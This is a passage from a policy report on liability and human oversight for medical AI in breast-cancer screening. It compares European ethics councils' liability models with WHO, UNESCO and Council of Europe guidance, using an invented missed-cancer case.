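| Reliance | The radiologist owes nothing if the software was trustworthy, and the woman must claim from the hospital or manufacturer | The protection does not apply, because the radiologist did not rely on the software |
| Reliance with professional reasonableness | The radiologist is liable if the all-clear was patently wrong | As above |
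| Deviance | The radiologist is liable, and trust in the software is no defence | The radiologist is liable |
| Deviance with shared responsibility | The hospital and manufacturer bear part of the cost if, for example, the threshold was badly set | They bear part of the cost if, for example, constant false alarms had taught radiologists to ignore flags |
| Neutrality | The fund pays without proof of fault | The fund may refuse, because the software was right |

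Neutrality is uncertain in Version B because the WHO had in mind a fund for people injured "due to the use of AI technologies". The woman in Version B was harmed because a radiologist rejected the technology's advice, so a fund limited to injuries caused by AI could leave her to claim under ordinary negligence law. A scheme for all medical injuries, such as New Zealand's, would avoid the problem.

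The reliance model also has a bias, because it protects only doctors who agree with the software. In the invented screening group, the software flagged 1,048 women, and the radiologists in the German example dismissed 904 of those flags, 4 of them wrongly. A pure reliance rule would leave the radiologists exposed to lawsuits over those 4 decisions but would protect them completely if they recalled every flagged woman. Fear of a lawsuit would push them to recall the 900 healthy women whose flags they now dismiss. To remove this pressure, the law would also have to protect doctors who depart from the software for good reasons.

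Professional reasonableness does not solve the problem in Version A either. The word "clear" on a screen is never obviously wrong by itself, so a duty to intervene has the same weakness in screening as the German plausibility check.

How harsh each model is for doctors depends on the standard it is combined with. Integration with deviance would be the harshest, since doctors would have to use the software and also be liable for its mistakes. Acceptance with reliance would be the mildest, since doctors could either ignore the software or rely on it without risking liability. In the councils' view, the right combination depends on what a country sees as the problem. If it mainly fears that AI will harm patients, negligence law should continue to deter carelessness and compensate victims. If it believes that relying on AI makes patients healthier, the problem is that some doctors resist AI,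 and a rule that punishes reliance would increase that resistance.

The councils say some conduct should bring liability in any case. They give four examples: using a system that fails the requirements for trustworthy AI, neglecting guidelines on human oversight, giving patients too little explanation for informed consent, and starting to use AI without adequate training.

### Why a verdict is not enough

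All of this assumes that a doctor can judge the software's output. The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils doubt that a doctor can do so if the system gives only its conclusion. For example, a certified and highly accurate system might report a tumour or a heart attack without explaining why. A doctor who agrees will usually be right, but one who wrongly overrules the system may be liable and cannot pass the cost on to the manufacturer. The doctor therefore has a reason to agree every time, which makes the review a formality.

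Their remedy is "human-in-the-reasoning". The system must give its user enough information to examine its recommendation and the assumptions behind it, explained at a level that suits the clinical context and the risk. It would then be fair to hold doctors responsible for overlooking an error in the software's reasoning, as they would be for overlooking one in a colleague's opinion.

The argument is strongest for flags, since the radiologist in Version B took the legal risk that the councils describe. It explains less about Version A, where disagreeing with the all-clear would have meant calling a woman back for screening follow-up. An unnecessary recall causes worry and a further examination but seldom a lawsuit. The radiologist in Version A more likely agreed because all-clears are almost always right, and a better-designed liability rule would not change that.

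All-clears are also harder to explain than suspected cancers, because the system has no suspicious area to outline. It could still report that dense tissue made the image hard to read, or that one spot scored just below the threshold. The radiologist could read this in seconds and see where a second look was most likely to help.

The comparison with a colleague is only partly convincing. A radiologist can ask a colleague whether she considered an old scar, and learns over the years which colleagues are careless. Software may give a plausible explanation that is unrelated to how it calculated its score. The French councils defined an adequate explanation as one that reflects how the system produced its result, whereas the joint opinion calls only for an "appropriate" level of explainability. The joint opinion also cites no study in which doctors who received explanations caught more errors.

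Human-in-the-reasoning can make a doctor's legal position worse. A radiologist who saw only the word "clear" can argue that nothing on the screen revealed the software's mistake, but one who received a page of reasons cannot, even if there was no time to read it. The councils partly anticipate this by setting conditions for holding doctors responsible: training, procedural safeguards and institutional awareness. They do not include reading time, without which the other conditions are of little use.

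The joint opinion says little about checking the software after patients have left. It mentions the WHO's "human warranty", which comes from the French human guarantee, and suggests that keeping a human in the loop can simplify this warranty. But if a doctor's check on each case replaces the French colleges, nobody meets afterwards to look for errors that recur across many patients. The reasons the software displays are unlikely to reveal that it keeps missing the same kind of tumour.

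### What the councils recommend

The recommendations assign a role to each of the parties in the worked case:

- **Health professionals** make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. They use only systems that the competent regulators have approved, and they inform patients of the benefits and risks.
- **Hospitals** bear civil liability by default. They can recover money from an individual professional only for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing.
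- **Manufacturers** may have to reimburse hospitals, and inaccurate software should count as a defective product.
- **Legislators** set up comprehensive insurance-based compensation, clarify when reliance on AI becomes a crime, and consider testing liability rules in "sandboxes".

#### Hospitals and insurance

The councils would allow a hospital's liability to be strict or presumed, depending on the legal system. Only presumed liability would let a hospital escape by proving that it was not at fault. The liability would prima facie cover every case in which the harm depends on how the AI system functioned. The justification is that hospitals should carry the risks of their own business. The patient would also have one obvious party to claim from, without needing to find out whether the threshold, the training data or the radiologist was to blame. The complexity of AI can make it hard for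 patients to establish fault and causation, according to the abstract of a WHO policy brief of 10 November 2026 in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026).

Presumed hospital liability would change little in Italy, where a 2017 law on medical liability already lets patients bring contract claims against hospitals, which must then show that they were not at fault. Strict liability would go further, because even a hospital that had taken proper care would have to pay. The 2017 law also allows a hospital to recover damages from its doctors only in cases of intent or gross negligence. The hospital rule is probably the councils' most important recommendation, but they did little to publicise it. In the press release, *Comitati di Etica e Bioetica di Portogallo, Spagna e Italia* (2026), the Comitato Nazionale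 per la Bioetica leads with the need for humans to make the final decision and asks only in general terms for producers and institutions to be more accountable. The one-page summary by the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils also omits the hospital rule. Cunha (2026), in *Conselhos de ética de Portugal, Espanha e Itália*, a report for the Portuguese broadcaster Renascença, likewise stressed the human decision.

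André Dias Pereira, vice-president of the Portuguese council and one of the joint opinion's five rapporteurs, had argued for compulsory insurance and compensation funds before the opinion, in *Inteligência artificial, saúde e direito* (2021). The councils expect insurance to make patients and doctors more confident, reduce defensive medicine and encourage doctors to report errors. More error reporting would matter most to future patients, because a radiologist who hides a missed cancer for fear of a lawsuit also hides the software's part in it. The councils do not specify who would pay the premiums, or whether patients who accept a payment would give up the right to sue.

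#### Accuracy as a product defect

European law has traditionally treated a product as defective if it is unsafe. The councils argue that software that misses a lesion may be safe but inaccurate, and they want inaccuracy to count as a defect. They acknowledge that this would significantly change the EU's product liability directive. A court might reach the same result without that change by treating a missed cancer as a safety failure, since the delay harms the patient.

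Either way, the court would need to establish how accurate a buyer or patient could expect the software to be. Software with a sensitivity of 90% can miss 6 of the 60 cancers in the invented screening group and still perform as its maker promised, so one missed cancer cannot prove a defect. Even ten misses would not be conclusive, because the same software would miss ten or more by chance in about one such group in fourteen. Showing that a system fell short of its advertised accuracy would take results from several years or several hospitals, which the woman in Version A could seldom gather. A hospital seeking its money back from the manufacturer would be in a better position to collect them.

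#### Criminal negligence

Criminal law in the three countries never imposes strict liability, so neither a hospital's payment nor a no-fault fund would settle whether someone committed a crime. The councils ask for more work on offences such as culpable homicide and personal injury. They want the law to define when a professional who relies uncritically on AI is criminally negligent, and to clarify the position of a producer that sells a system with design flaws it knew or should have known about.

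They do not propose a definition. This is a serious omission, because an insurer that pays compensation still cannot protect a radiologist from a conviction. As long as the boundary is unclear, doctors who fear prosecution may continue to practise the defensive medicine that the councils hope to reduce.

#### Liability sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The councils suggest a similar trial for liability rules, and propose a working group to prepare it. The group would ask whether current rules will still be adequate if the standard of care changes, and whether the law should actively promote the use of AI. Policymakers, regulators, developers and clinicians could then test a liability framework before a country adopted it widely.

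The councils refer to the sandboxes in Article 57 of the AI Act, but that article would not be enough, because under its 2024 text companies in a sandbox remain liable under existing law for damage to others. A live test of the reliance model would need a law removing some patients' claims against their doctors and a guarantee that those patients would still be compensated. It would be easier to start by having judges decide a set of past missed-cancer cases under each of the three models. Researchers could then compare who received money and how much each case cost. However, only a live test could show whether doctors would read images more carefully.

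### Can the doctor decide if the hospital pays?

In principle, leaving the final decision to a doctor fits well with holding the hospital liable, since employers in many trades pay for mistakes made by employees who exercise their own judgement. Hospital liability may even improve doctors' decisions, because a hospital that is liable for hasty readings has a financial reason to give its radiologists more time. Neither the Italian appeal to vigilance nor the French college provides that incentive.

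The hospital also has a reason to control its radiologists. Version B leaves a record when a doctor rejects a correct warning, and managers may want to prevent such records. If a follow-up examination cost the hospital €150, recalling the 904 women whose flags the radiologists dismissed would cost about €136,000. If the hospital expected to pay more than that in compensation for the 4 missed cancers among them, it would save money by ordering radiologists to recall every woman with a flag. This calculation leaves out the anxiety of the 900 healthy women. Under such an order, the managers would have made the decision, although the radiologists would still sign the reports.

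The councils want the law to protect doctors' autonomy but do not discuss this pressure from employers. Brazil's medical council addresses it with a ban on subordinating doctors' conduct to targets. A similar rule would strengthen the joint opinion.

Requiring a human decision causes a different problem when the hospital tries to recover money from the manufacturer, which can argue that its software only made a suggestion and that the radiologist's decision caused the harm. The WHO guidance describes one form of this defence, the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a doctor's decision breaks the chain of causation between a manufacturer that gave adequate warnings and the patient's injury. The doctrine is mainly American, but a manufacturer could try a similar argument in Portugal or Spain. The joint opinion gives hospitals recourse against manufacturers but does not explain how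 far the doctor's agreement with the software should reduce it. If courts accepted the manufacturer's argument in full, the hospital would bear the whole cost of a badly chosen threshold.

Liability also depends on what counts as gross negligence, which the councils don't define. A radiologist who signs a hundred all-clears after a glance at each image might seem grossly negligent, but in an understaffed department the same conduct might be normal. If courts call it gross negligence, doctors lose their protection in a situation that automation bias tends to produce. The hospital pays if courts call it ordinary negligence, and must then rely on supervision and professional discipline to change the radiologist's habits.

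Self-employed doctors in private practice may have no hospital to take responsibility first. The councils say the law should protect both these doctors' autonomy and their patients' right to compensation, but do not explain how. Compulsory insurance would be the obvious solution, though a small practice would have less power than a hospital to recover the cost from a manufacturer.

The recommendations also leave unclear who must make the final decision and which decisions this requirement covers. They refer to "human professionals", which could include nurses and radiographers, while Italian law reserves the decision for those who practise the medical profession. The recommendations mention diagnosis and treatment but not screening. The councils accept that highly reliable systems may operate with "some degree of autonomy" in well-defined contexts, provided that human oversight continues.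 They do not explain whether a human would still be making the final decision if a system cleared mammograms by itself under a doctor's general supervision. They also want liability to reflect a system's autonomy and risk, but their recommendation links minimal human intervention to lower risk. They presumably meant minimal intervention by the system.

The hospital rule works differently in the two versions of the missed cancer. In Version A, the software wrongly cleared the image, so the harm plausibly depended on how the system functioned, and the woman could use the strict or presumed liability that the councils propose. The hospital might still argue that the radiologist would have missed the lesion without the software. In Version B, the software functioned correctly and the radiologist overrode it. The hospital would still be the default defendant, but in a country where patients ordinarily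 have to prove fault, the woman would have to show that the radiologist was negligent. What she has to prove would therefore depend on whether the software was right, and she might need the hospital's own records to find that out.

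## International bodies and other national councils

The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils took their idea of a compensation fund from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Advice on medical AI has also come from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The three organisations write for very different health systems, including some in which most patients never see a specialist. All three want people to stay in charge, but the WHO and UNESCO leave more room than the Italian committee does for software to make some decisions by itself.

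The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some of the same people worked on several of them. The WHO appointed an expert group on AI in health care in September 2019. One member, Roli Mathur, came from the Indian Council of Medical Research, which later issued its own guidelines. David Gruson, who promoted the French human guarantee, was an observer. Andreas Reis, who helped lead the WHO's work, later sat on the seven-member group that drafted the Council of Europe's report.

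### The WHO: people in control, with an exception

The WHO published guidance on medical AI in 2021, and ITU reissued it in June 2022. Under the first of its six principles, autonomy, people should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The amount of oversight can depend on a system's risk, but it must always be "meaningful". The WHO's examples are deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision, varying how much discretion the clinician has, and building software that ranks several options instead of giving one answer. Clinicians could then override the software, and people could take back any autonomy they had given it.

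Software that ranks mammograms from most to least suspicious would suit a screening department. The radiologist still reads every image and can start with the hardest ones while fresh. But the order also shows which images are probably clear, so the radiologist may still hurry through the last hundred.

Later in the same guidance, the WHO makes an exception, saying that letting AI make specific, well-defined decisions "may be entirely justified" if compelling clinical evidence shows that the system does the task better than a person. It reasons that keeping these decisions with people would then lead to avoidable illness and deaths without any benefit. The Italian committee also wanted trials in which software outperformed doctors, but only as a condition for letting doctors use it.

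The exception is compatible with "full control" only if control can mean control over the system. People would choose the task, examine the evidence and withdraw the permission if results got worse, but would not decide about each patient. The WHO did not draw this distinction. It doubted that medical AI would ever become fully autonomous, and noted that laws increasingly protect people from significant decisions made by a machine alone.

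The WHO and the German Ethics Council also differ on staff shortages. The Council rejects them as a reason for replacing doctors completely, while the WHO holds that a use of AI may be worth its risks in a poor country without enough health workers even if it is not in a rich one. The WHO's argument is easier to defend for a single test than for a doctor's whole role, so the two bodies disagree less than they first appear to.

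The WHO adds the condition that patients must be able to get treatment for what the software finds, which the European councils hardly needed to consider. The International Council of Nurses told the WHO that some countries withhold certain endoscopic screening services because too few patients could have the surgery that might follow. A cheap program that finds breast cancers would do little good in a district with no surgeon, and would frighten women who couldn't get treatment.

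### What a clinician needs to know about the software

The WHO wants AI to be explainable as far as possible, but it does not think doctors must always be able to follow a system's reasoning. Doctors use some treatments before anyone knows how they work. It may be more important to explain how developers validated the system and whether it is reliable under the present conditions of use. Clinicians also need to know who built the model, what data they trained it on and which variables it uses.

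This differs from the "human-in-the-reasoning" that the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils proposed, which would let the doctor examine the grounds for a particular output. A hospital that learns from validation data that the manufacturer tested its software only on women over 50 can decide not to use it for younger women. But in Version A of the missed-cancer case, where the software wrongly cleared the image, the woman was 56 and the test results would have given the radiologist no reason to doubt the all-clear. Validation data have the advantage that outsiders can check them.

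The WHO also describes what happens when software and doctor disagree, which it calls "peer disagreement". Two doctors can argue until one changes her mind, but a doctor could not argue with the systems the WHO considered. The software adds little if the doctor ignores it, and deferring to it may weaken the doctor's authority and accountability. The WHO knew of no clear rule for settling such disagreements. In screening, a second radiologist could read the disputed image, a practical option that the French councils' interest in collective discussion also suggests. In the German example, radiologists dismissed 904 flags among 10,000 women, so this would add about 9% to the number of readings.

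### Why clinicians should not answer alone

The WHO argues against holding clinicians solely accountable when AI contributes to harm. Clinicians do not control the software or its recommendations, they may not understand how it turns data into a result, and the hospital may have chosen it for them. Holding them solely accountable would make them "scapegoats" and could let technology companies avoid accountability. But the WHO does not excuse clinicians altogether, because a doctor who expects no consequences may approve the output without checking it.

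A clinician who was trained to use the software but misused it may have to answer for the mistake. If the algorithm or its training data contained errors, responsibility may instead lie with whoever developed or tested it. When a whole health system adopts a product, the government agency or institution that selected, validated and deployed it may be accountable. The missed-cancer case could therefore involve another accountable party, such as a national screening programme that bought the software for every hospital and left the radiologist and the hospital's managers no choice.

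The WHO worries that when many people contribute to a system, each can blame the others. To give all of them a reason to prevent harm, it suggests a model of "collective responsibility", in which everyone involved in developing and deploying the AI is responsible, regardless of what they intended or how little they could control the result. Taken literally, the model conflicts with the WHO's own argument that clinicians should not be solely responsible for what they cannot control. It makes more sense as a shared duty to remedy harm. The WHO's remedies include compensation, rehabilitation and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. A radiologist can hardly give that guarantee, but the manufacturer can correct the software and the hospital can stop using it.

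The WHO says institutions must also take responsibility for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms produced them. Five years later, the three southern European councils turned a similar idea into a rule that hospitals pay first.

The WHO's main proposal for continuing oversight is "human warranty", which comes from the French human guarantee. Professionals, patients and designers agree on critical points at which people will check an algorithm, during development and in use. Regulators or other supervisory authorities should ultimately validate this work, which would give the process more official weight than a French college has.

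The WHO's guidance states that the revised French bioethics law includes standards for a human warranty, but the law of August 2021 does not. The WHO wrote the guidance before the final vote, and the passage stayed in the 2022 reissue. A ministry that relied on the passage would wrongly believe that France had already tested a human warranty as a legal duty.

### Chatbots and patients without a clinician

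In January 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, generative AI systems that can process and produce several kinds of content, such as text and images. General chatbots are the best-known examples. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) treats such a product as the result of a chain of decisions. A developer trains the general model, a provider builds a health service on it, and a deployer, such as a hospital or ministry, puts the service into use. The developer may not have intended the model for medicine, and the hospital may be unable to inspect it.

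The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. Governments have the main responsibility for setting standards, as Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024) explains. The recommendations most relevant to oversight divide the work like this:

| Who | What the WHO wants |
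|---|---|
| Developers | Involve clinicians and patients from the early stages; design models for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy; anticipate secondary effects |
| Governments | Have a regulator assess and approve models for health care where resources permit; require independent audits after large-scale release, with published results |
| Deployers | Avoid settings for which the model is unsuitable; tell users about known risks and errors |

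Governments can also use money to influence developers. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* reports a recommendation that governments fund computing power and public data sets, and open them only to developers who follow ethical principles. This could help a university that wants to build a medical model, but it would give governments little influence over a large company that already has its own computers and data.

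The WHO accepts that companies' voluntary commitments may reduce some risks in the short term, but it does not accept them as a replacement for government oversight. In 2021 it had given reasons for this doubt: companies usually monitor their own compliance, the public has little part in writing the commitments, and nobody can enforce them in court.

These duties on developers and governments matter because most of the councils' advice assumes that a clinician stands between the software and the patient, and patients can use chatbots on their own. The WHO lists patients' own use of these models as a separate category, with risks that include false statements, manipulation, less contact with clinicians and care delivered outside the health system. If the woman in the worked case had noticed a lump six months after her mammogram and asked a chatbot about it, the chatbot might have told her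 that a recent normal result made cancer unlikely. She might then never have gone to a doctor, in which case a rule requiring a doctor to make the decision would not have protected her.

The WHO also lists automation bias among the risks of using these models in medical education. Students who have always relied on software may never acquire the skills that an experienced radiologist loses by relying on it. Training doctors against deskilling, as the German recommendation proposes, would therefore have to start in medical school.

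### The Oviedo Convention and professional standards

The WHO's guidance on AI is only advice, but the Council of Europe can also draw on a treaty. The Council's *The Oviedo Convention and human rights principles regarding health* describes the 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (the Oviedo Convention) as a framework of general principles that states are meant to translate into domestic law. The convention binds only states that ratify it. France, Portugal and Spain have done so, Italy has signed but not completed ratification, and Germany and the United Kingdom have not signed.

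The Convention does not mention AI. Four of its articles nevertheless apply to the relationship between patient and doctor when software is involved:

- Article 3 requires equitable access to health care of appropriate quality.
- Article 4 requires that care follow "relevant professional obligations and standards".
- Article 5 requires free and informed consent, which the patient can withdraw at any time.
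- Article 10 protects private life and entitles people to know the information collected about their health.

Article 4 of the Convention is the most relevant to oversight, and it does not guarantee that a human will always perform a given task. According to the Convention's explanatory report, the current state of the art determines what skill patients can expect, and medical progress eliminates outdated methods. If competent radiologists come to use AI routinely, Article 4 could count against a hospital that does not use it. This is close to what the joint opinion calls AI integration.

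Article 10 could help the woman in Version A. The explanatory report extends the right to know to all information collected about a person's health. If the hospital kept the software's numerical score as well as the word "clear", she could reasonably argue that the score falls under this right. A score just below the threshold would suggest that the software would have flagged her cancer with slightly different settings.

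#### Brent Mittelstadt's study

In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of national parliamentarians, adopted the recommendation *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*. It called for guarantees that adequately trained professionals would always validate medical decisions made with AI. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee then commissioned a study of how AI would affect the relationship between doctors and patients.

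In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the doctor-patient relationship*, Mittelstadt (2021) wrote that the medical profession requires doctors to put patients' interests first because patients are vulnerable and know less than their doctors. Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention relies on such professional standards, but Mittelstadt found it unclear whether developers, manufacturers and other suppliers of AI would have to meet them. If software takes over more of a patient's care, more of that care may come from people who never accepted a doctor's obligations.

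Mittelstadt then explained how the protection a doctor gives patients can weaken even while the doctor is still present. Clinicians may trust software because it seems objective or complex, without proof that it works. They may also lose the expertise they need to spot its errors. In both cases the patient depends more on the software being right, so Mittelstadt considered robust validation essential before clinical use, to provide the safety that human expertise used to provide. In 2021, however, he found that many medical AI systems had no evidence of clinical efficacy.

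Testing can replace only part of what a doctor provides. It can show how many cancers a program finds, but it does not require anyone to explain a result to a patient or notice that she is frightened. Mittelstadt warned that doctors who rely on measurements from apps and monitors may stop listening to patients' own accounts, including what they say about parts of their lives that no device records.

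He proposed a public register of medical AI systems, and binding requirements where AI clearly affects rights under the Convention. A register would help hospitals where staff do not know that their equipment contains AI, as in some French hospitals. He also thought AI was unlikely to replace human expertise outright within five years, a period that ends this month. The French associations' complaints about results that no professional had reread suggest that replacement can also happen one type of report at a time.

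#### The biomedicine committee's report of 2024

The Council of Europe then published its *Report on the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024). Its seven drafters, from six countries and the WHO, met seven times between October 2022 and March 2024. They wrote "patient–doctor relationship" throughout, reversing the usual order to put the patient first. The report is not binding and does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official policy.

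The drafters do not repeat the Assembly's demand that a professional validate every decision. They ask for "human meaningful control", supported by regulatory approval, quality checks and ways to question a system's output. They also make several requests about professional standards:

- Standards of care should not slip when a hospital introduces AI.
- Professionals should be free to oppose an output that is too uncertain, such as a possible false positive in radiology.
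- Training should cover a system's essential elements, its weaknesses and how to discuss its results with patients.
- Health professionals and developers should work towards shared responsibility and liability.

The drafters are more relaxed about deskilling than most councils. They accept that doctors may lose some skills and need others when a new technology arrives, but say that the loss "should not happen too fast". This is realistic, since few doctors today could practise without modern scanners. Speed matters because a hospital needs enough people who can still work unaided if the software fails.

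Their most original suggestion is that professionals who use AI in line with their training and the instructions "could be indemnified against adverse outcomes". This resembles the joint opinion's reliance model, but the indemnity depends on using the software properly rather than on agreeing with it. A radiologist who followed the instructions could therefore qualify in both Version A and Version B, despite overriding a correct flag in Version B. This would remove the incentive to recall every woman the software flags.

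Manufacturers write the instructions, so a cautious company could tell radiologists to study every image as if the software had produced no result. Almost any missed cancer would then look like a breach of the instructions, and the radiologist would lose the indemnity. The drafters do not say who would fund the indemnity or who would check that the instructions were realistic.

The drafters want patients to be able to refuse AI and to get a second opinion without it, where possible. This would be valuable to a patient facing an operation but less useful in screening, because a woman who receives a normal result rarely asks for another opinion. The drafters also expect that some clinicians will become unable to provide care without AI, which would make the right hard to exercise. To honour it, a health service would have to make sure that some doctors regularly practise without AI.

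The drafters called the relationship "inherently human" partly because, they wrote, AI systems do not ask questions and converse only when prompted. That reason is out of date, since chatbots now readily ask patients follow-up questions. The drafters' concern that software may miss the hidden psychological or social causes of an illness does not depend on that claim.

The drafters also fear two-tier care, in which wealthier patients see doctors and poorer ones get chatbots, but they recognise that poorer patients could instead miss out on the best technology. Article 3 therefore gives no simple answer about human oversight. Requiring a doctor for every decision might protect patients in cities but leave those in remote areas with no service.

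### UNESCO on ceding control

UNESCO's recommendation has a wider reach than the Oviedo Convention but no binding force. UNESCO (2021) adopted it on 23 November 2021 for AI in general, and member states apply it voluntarily. Four of its passages bear on who may decide and who must answer:

- **Paragraph 26:** people should make the final determination when a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death.
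- **Paragraph 35:** it must always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to people or "existing legal entities".
- **Paragraph 36:** people may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. As a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions.
- **Paragraph 123(e):** humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

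Paragraph 36 distinguishes a decision made by software from the decision to let software make it. If a hospital lets software clear mammograms, the people who chose to allow this remain responsible for the results, including in cases they never saw. The hospital's managers could not defend themselves by saying that no member of staff had looked at the images.

This general permission does not cover diagnosis and treatment, for which paragraph 123(e) sets a stricter rule. It is unclear which rule covers screening, because radiologists are sorting apparently healthy women into those who need more tests and those who do not, which is arguably not yet a diagnosis. The rule on life and death is also hard to apply. In the invented group of 10,000 women, an all-clear is wrong for about one woman in 1,500. The result is routine for nearly everyone, but for that woman it may determine whether doctors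 find her cancer in time.

Like the joint opinion, UNESCO does not reserve the decision for doctors. It is firmer on responsibility than the Italian committee, which mentioned making machines legally liable but did not endorse the idea. UNESCO refers to existing legal entities, which rules out creating a new legal person for the software. Manufacturers and hospitals can be legal entities, so liability need not always fall on an individual.

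UNESCO counts "inclusive public oversight" as a form of human oversight, alongside supervision by individuals. In health care, it wants professionals and patients to join development teams as experts in their own field. This resembles the French human guarantee, although UNESCO does not prescribe meetings or reviews of past cases. UNESCO also wants users to be able to refuse to interact with an AI that imitates a person and ask for a human instead. A patient talking to a hospital's chatbot can do this at once, but a woman whose mammogram is processed by software in another room must first be told about it.

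### Switzerland: no third partner in the consultation

Of the national contributions, a Swiss article differs most clearly from the trend towards shared responsibility. In September 2025, Paul Hoff, a psychiatrist and president of the Central Ethics Committee of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, published *Fortschritt und medizinethische Herausforderung* in the Swiss doctors' journal. He wrote it under his own name, and the committee did not adopt it as an opinion. The academy is also separate from Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics.

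Hoff welcomes AI as an aid but warns against treating it as an equal partner that turns the dialogue between patient and doctor into a "trialogue". Mittelstadt had written that the relationship already seemed to be becoming one between doctor, patient and AI. Hoff objects that people would then trust an algorithm more than is justified. He gives the example of depression, where software can count symptoms and determine much faster than a doctor whether they meet the criteria for a severe episode. But the software has no access to what losing the will to live feels like, which a doctor may come to understand by talking to the patient.

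Hoff argues that an algorithm cannot bear responsibility because it is a program made by people. Responsibility remains with those who act. Patients are responsible for what they tell the doctor, and doctors for how they conduct diagnosis and treatment, whether or not AI supported the process. He leaves objections to the line between persons and non-persons to philosophers, because such objections do not help a clinician guide a patient through a difficult decision. The German Ethics Council reached a similar conclusion after a much longer argument about intention and action.

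Including the patient is a useful addition, since neither doctor nor software can take account of a symptom that nobody mentions. But the article contains little about hospitals and manufacturers beyond a request that doctors' experience inform the development of the tools. Its position is defensible as an account of a doctor's moral duty, because a radiologist owes the woman a careful reading with or without software. If it were used as a basis for liability, the radiologist would also answer for a badly chosen threshold, which would cause the overload that the joint opinion warns about.

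Hoff also gives health professionals a duty to recognise useful AI and adopt it for their patients, so a doctor who avoided a proven tool out of attachment to the traditional consultation would fail patients too.

### Britain and Belgium: cheaper staff and untested groups

The United Kingdom has no official ethics council like those in France and Germany, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body founded in 1991, does much of the same work. In its 2018 briefing on AI in health care, the council mostly identifies problems and takes no position on who should decide or pay.

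According to Chief Healthcare Executive, the Nuffield Council feared that hospitals might use better AI to justify hiring less skilled staff, who could not recognise the software's errors or work without it. This problem receives little attention elsewhere. Most councils discuss deskilling as something that happens to an individual doctor over time, but here the hospital replaces experienced staff with cheaper ones, without any individual losing skill. A minimum qualification for the person who reviews the software's output would prevent this, but training existing radiologists would not.

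The Nuffield Council also noted that software may serve aims other than the patient's interest, such as saving money. A screening service that pays for every recall has a reason to set a high threshold, which flags fewer scans but misses more cancers. A radiologist who is loyal to each patient may still depend on a system that someone has adjusted to fit a budget.

Belgium's National High Council for Persons with Disabilities, which is separate from the country's advisory committee on bioethics, made the news in March 2026 with a warning about medical AI. The Brussels Times reports that the council wants the relationship between doctor and patient to remain "human-to-human". It fears that reliance on AI could become normal, even though doctors currently oversee the decisions. Its main proposals are central validation of medical AI, mandatory bias tests and health care rules that go beyond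 the AI Act.

These proposals address an error that a doctor's case-by-case review is unlikely to reveal. Some women with disabilities cannot hold the usual position for a mammogram, so their images may look different from those used to train the software. If the software misses more cancers in this group, a radiologist who sees a few such women a year will not notice the pattern, but a central test on several hundred of their images could reveal it. A disability council is well placed to ask for such a test, since a general ethics council may have no member who has been through this kind of examination.

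### Advice outside Europe

The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 guidelines on AI are the most direct national counterpart to the WHO's text outside Europe. They cover care as well as research. The council is the government's medical research body, not an ethics council like those of France or Italy, but its ethical guidelines influence hospitals and researchers. Like the WHO, it wants people to have complete control over medical decisions. It also supports keeping a human in the loop and calls for regular internal and external audits of AI systems.

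This position is demanding in a country where many rural patients live far from a specialist. A requirement for human control is easy to meet in a well-staffed city hospital, but in a village clinic it may mean that a nurse approves a result she has no training to question, or that the patient waits for a doctor elsewhere to confirm it. The WHO's allowance for places with too few health workers addresses this situation more directly.

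In Singapore, the Bioethics Advisory Committee has dealt with AI and big data in biomedical research, but the rules that matter most to patients are in the guidelines on AI in care that the health ministry and two other public agencies issued in 2021. Sweden's National Council on Medical Ethics and Austria's Bioethics Commission both published texts on medical AI in 2020, before patients had general chatbots to consult.

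The United States has no national ethics council. President Barack Obama's bioethics commission closed in 2017, and professional bodies, regulators and individual states now address these questions instead. The American College of Physicians would allow autonomous AI in rare, low-risk cases. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license doctors, took a stricter position on responsibility in 2024, stating that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

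That principle is clear when a physician chooses the tool, but it fits poorly when an employer has installed it. This was one of the WHO's reasons for not holding clinicians solely accountable. The federation represents bodies that discipline doctors and have no power over software companies, so they naturally concentrate on the doctor. An ethics council with a wider remit might have asked more of the manufacturer.

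American regulators have decided some of these questions in practice. A year after the presidential commission closed, the Food and Drug Administration authorised LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. At the time, the United States had no national ethics body to advise on whether a machine should do this.

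## Should AI ever decide without a clinician?

The eye-screening software LumineticsCore takes over one narrow task and leaves the rest of the patient's care to doctors. The European councils mostly object to a larger change, replacing the doctor in charge of a patient. They say less about single tasks, and they disagree about them. Italian law reserves every decision for a doctor, while the WHO would let software make well-defined decisions if strong evidence shows that it makes them better than people do.

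The joint opinion by the National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, Spanish Bioethics Committee and Italian Committee for Bioethics falls between these positions. It accepts some AI autonomy in well-defined contexts but does not name any. Nobody in this debate wants the machine to be responsible, and nearly everyone wants a doctor in charge of the patient. They disagree about whether a person must also decide every case, including the many routine ones, such as normal mammograms.

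### Task, risk and the chance to step in

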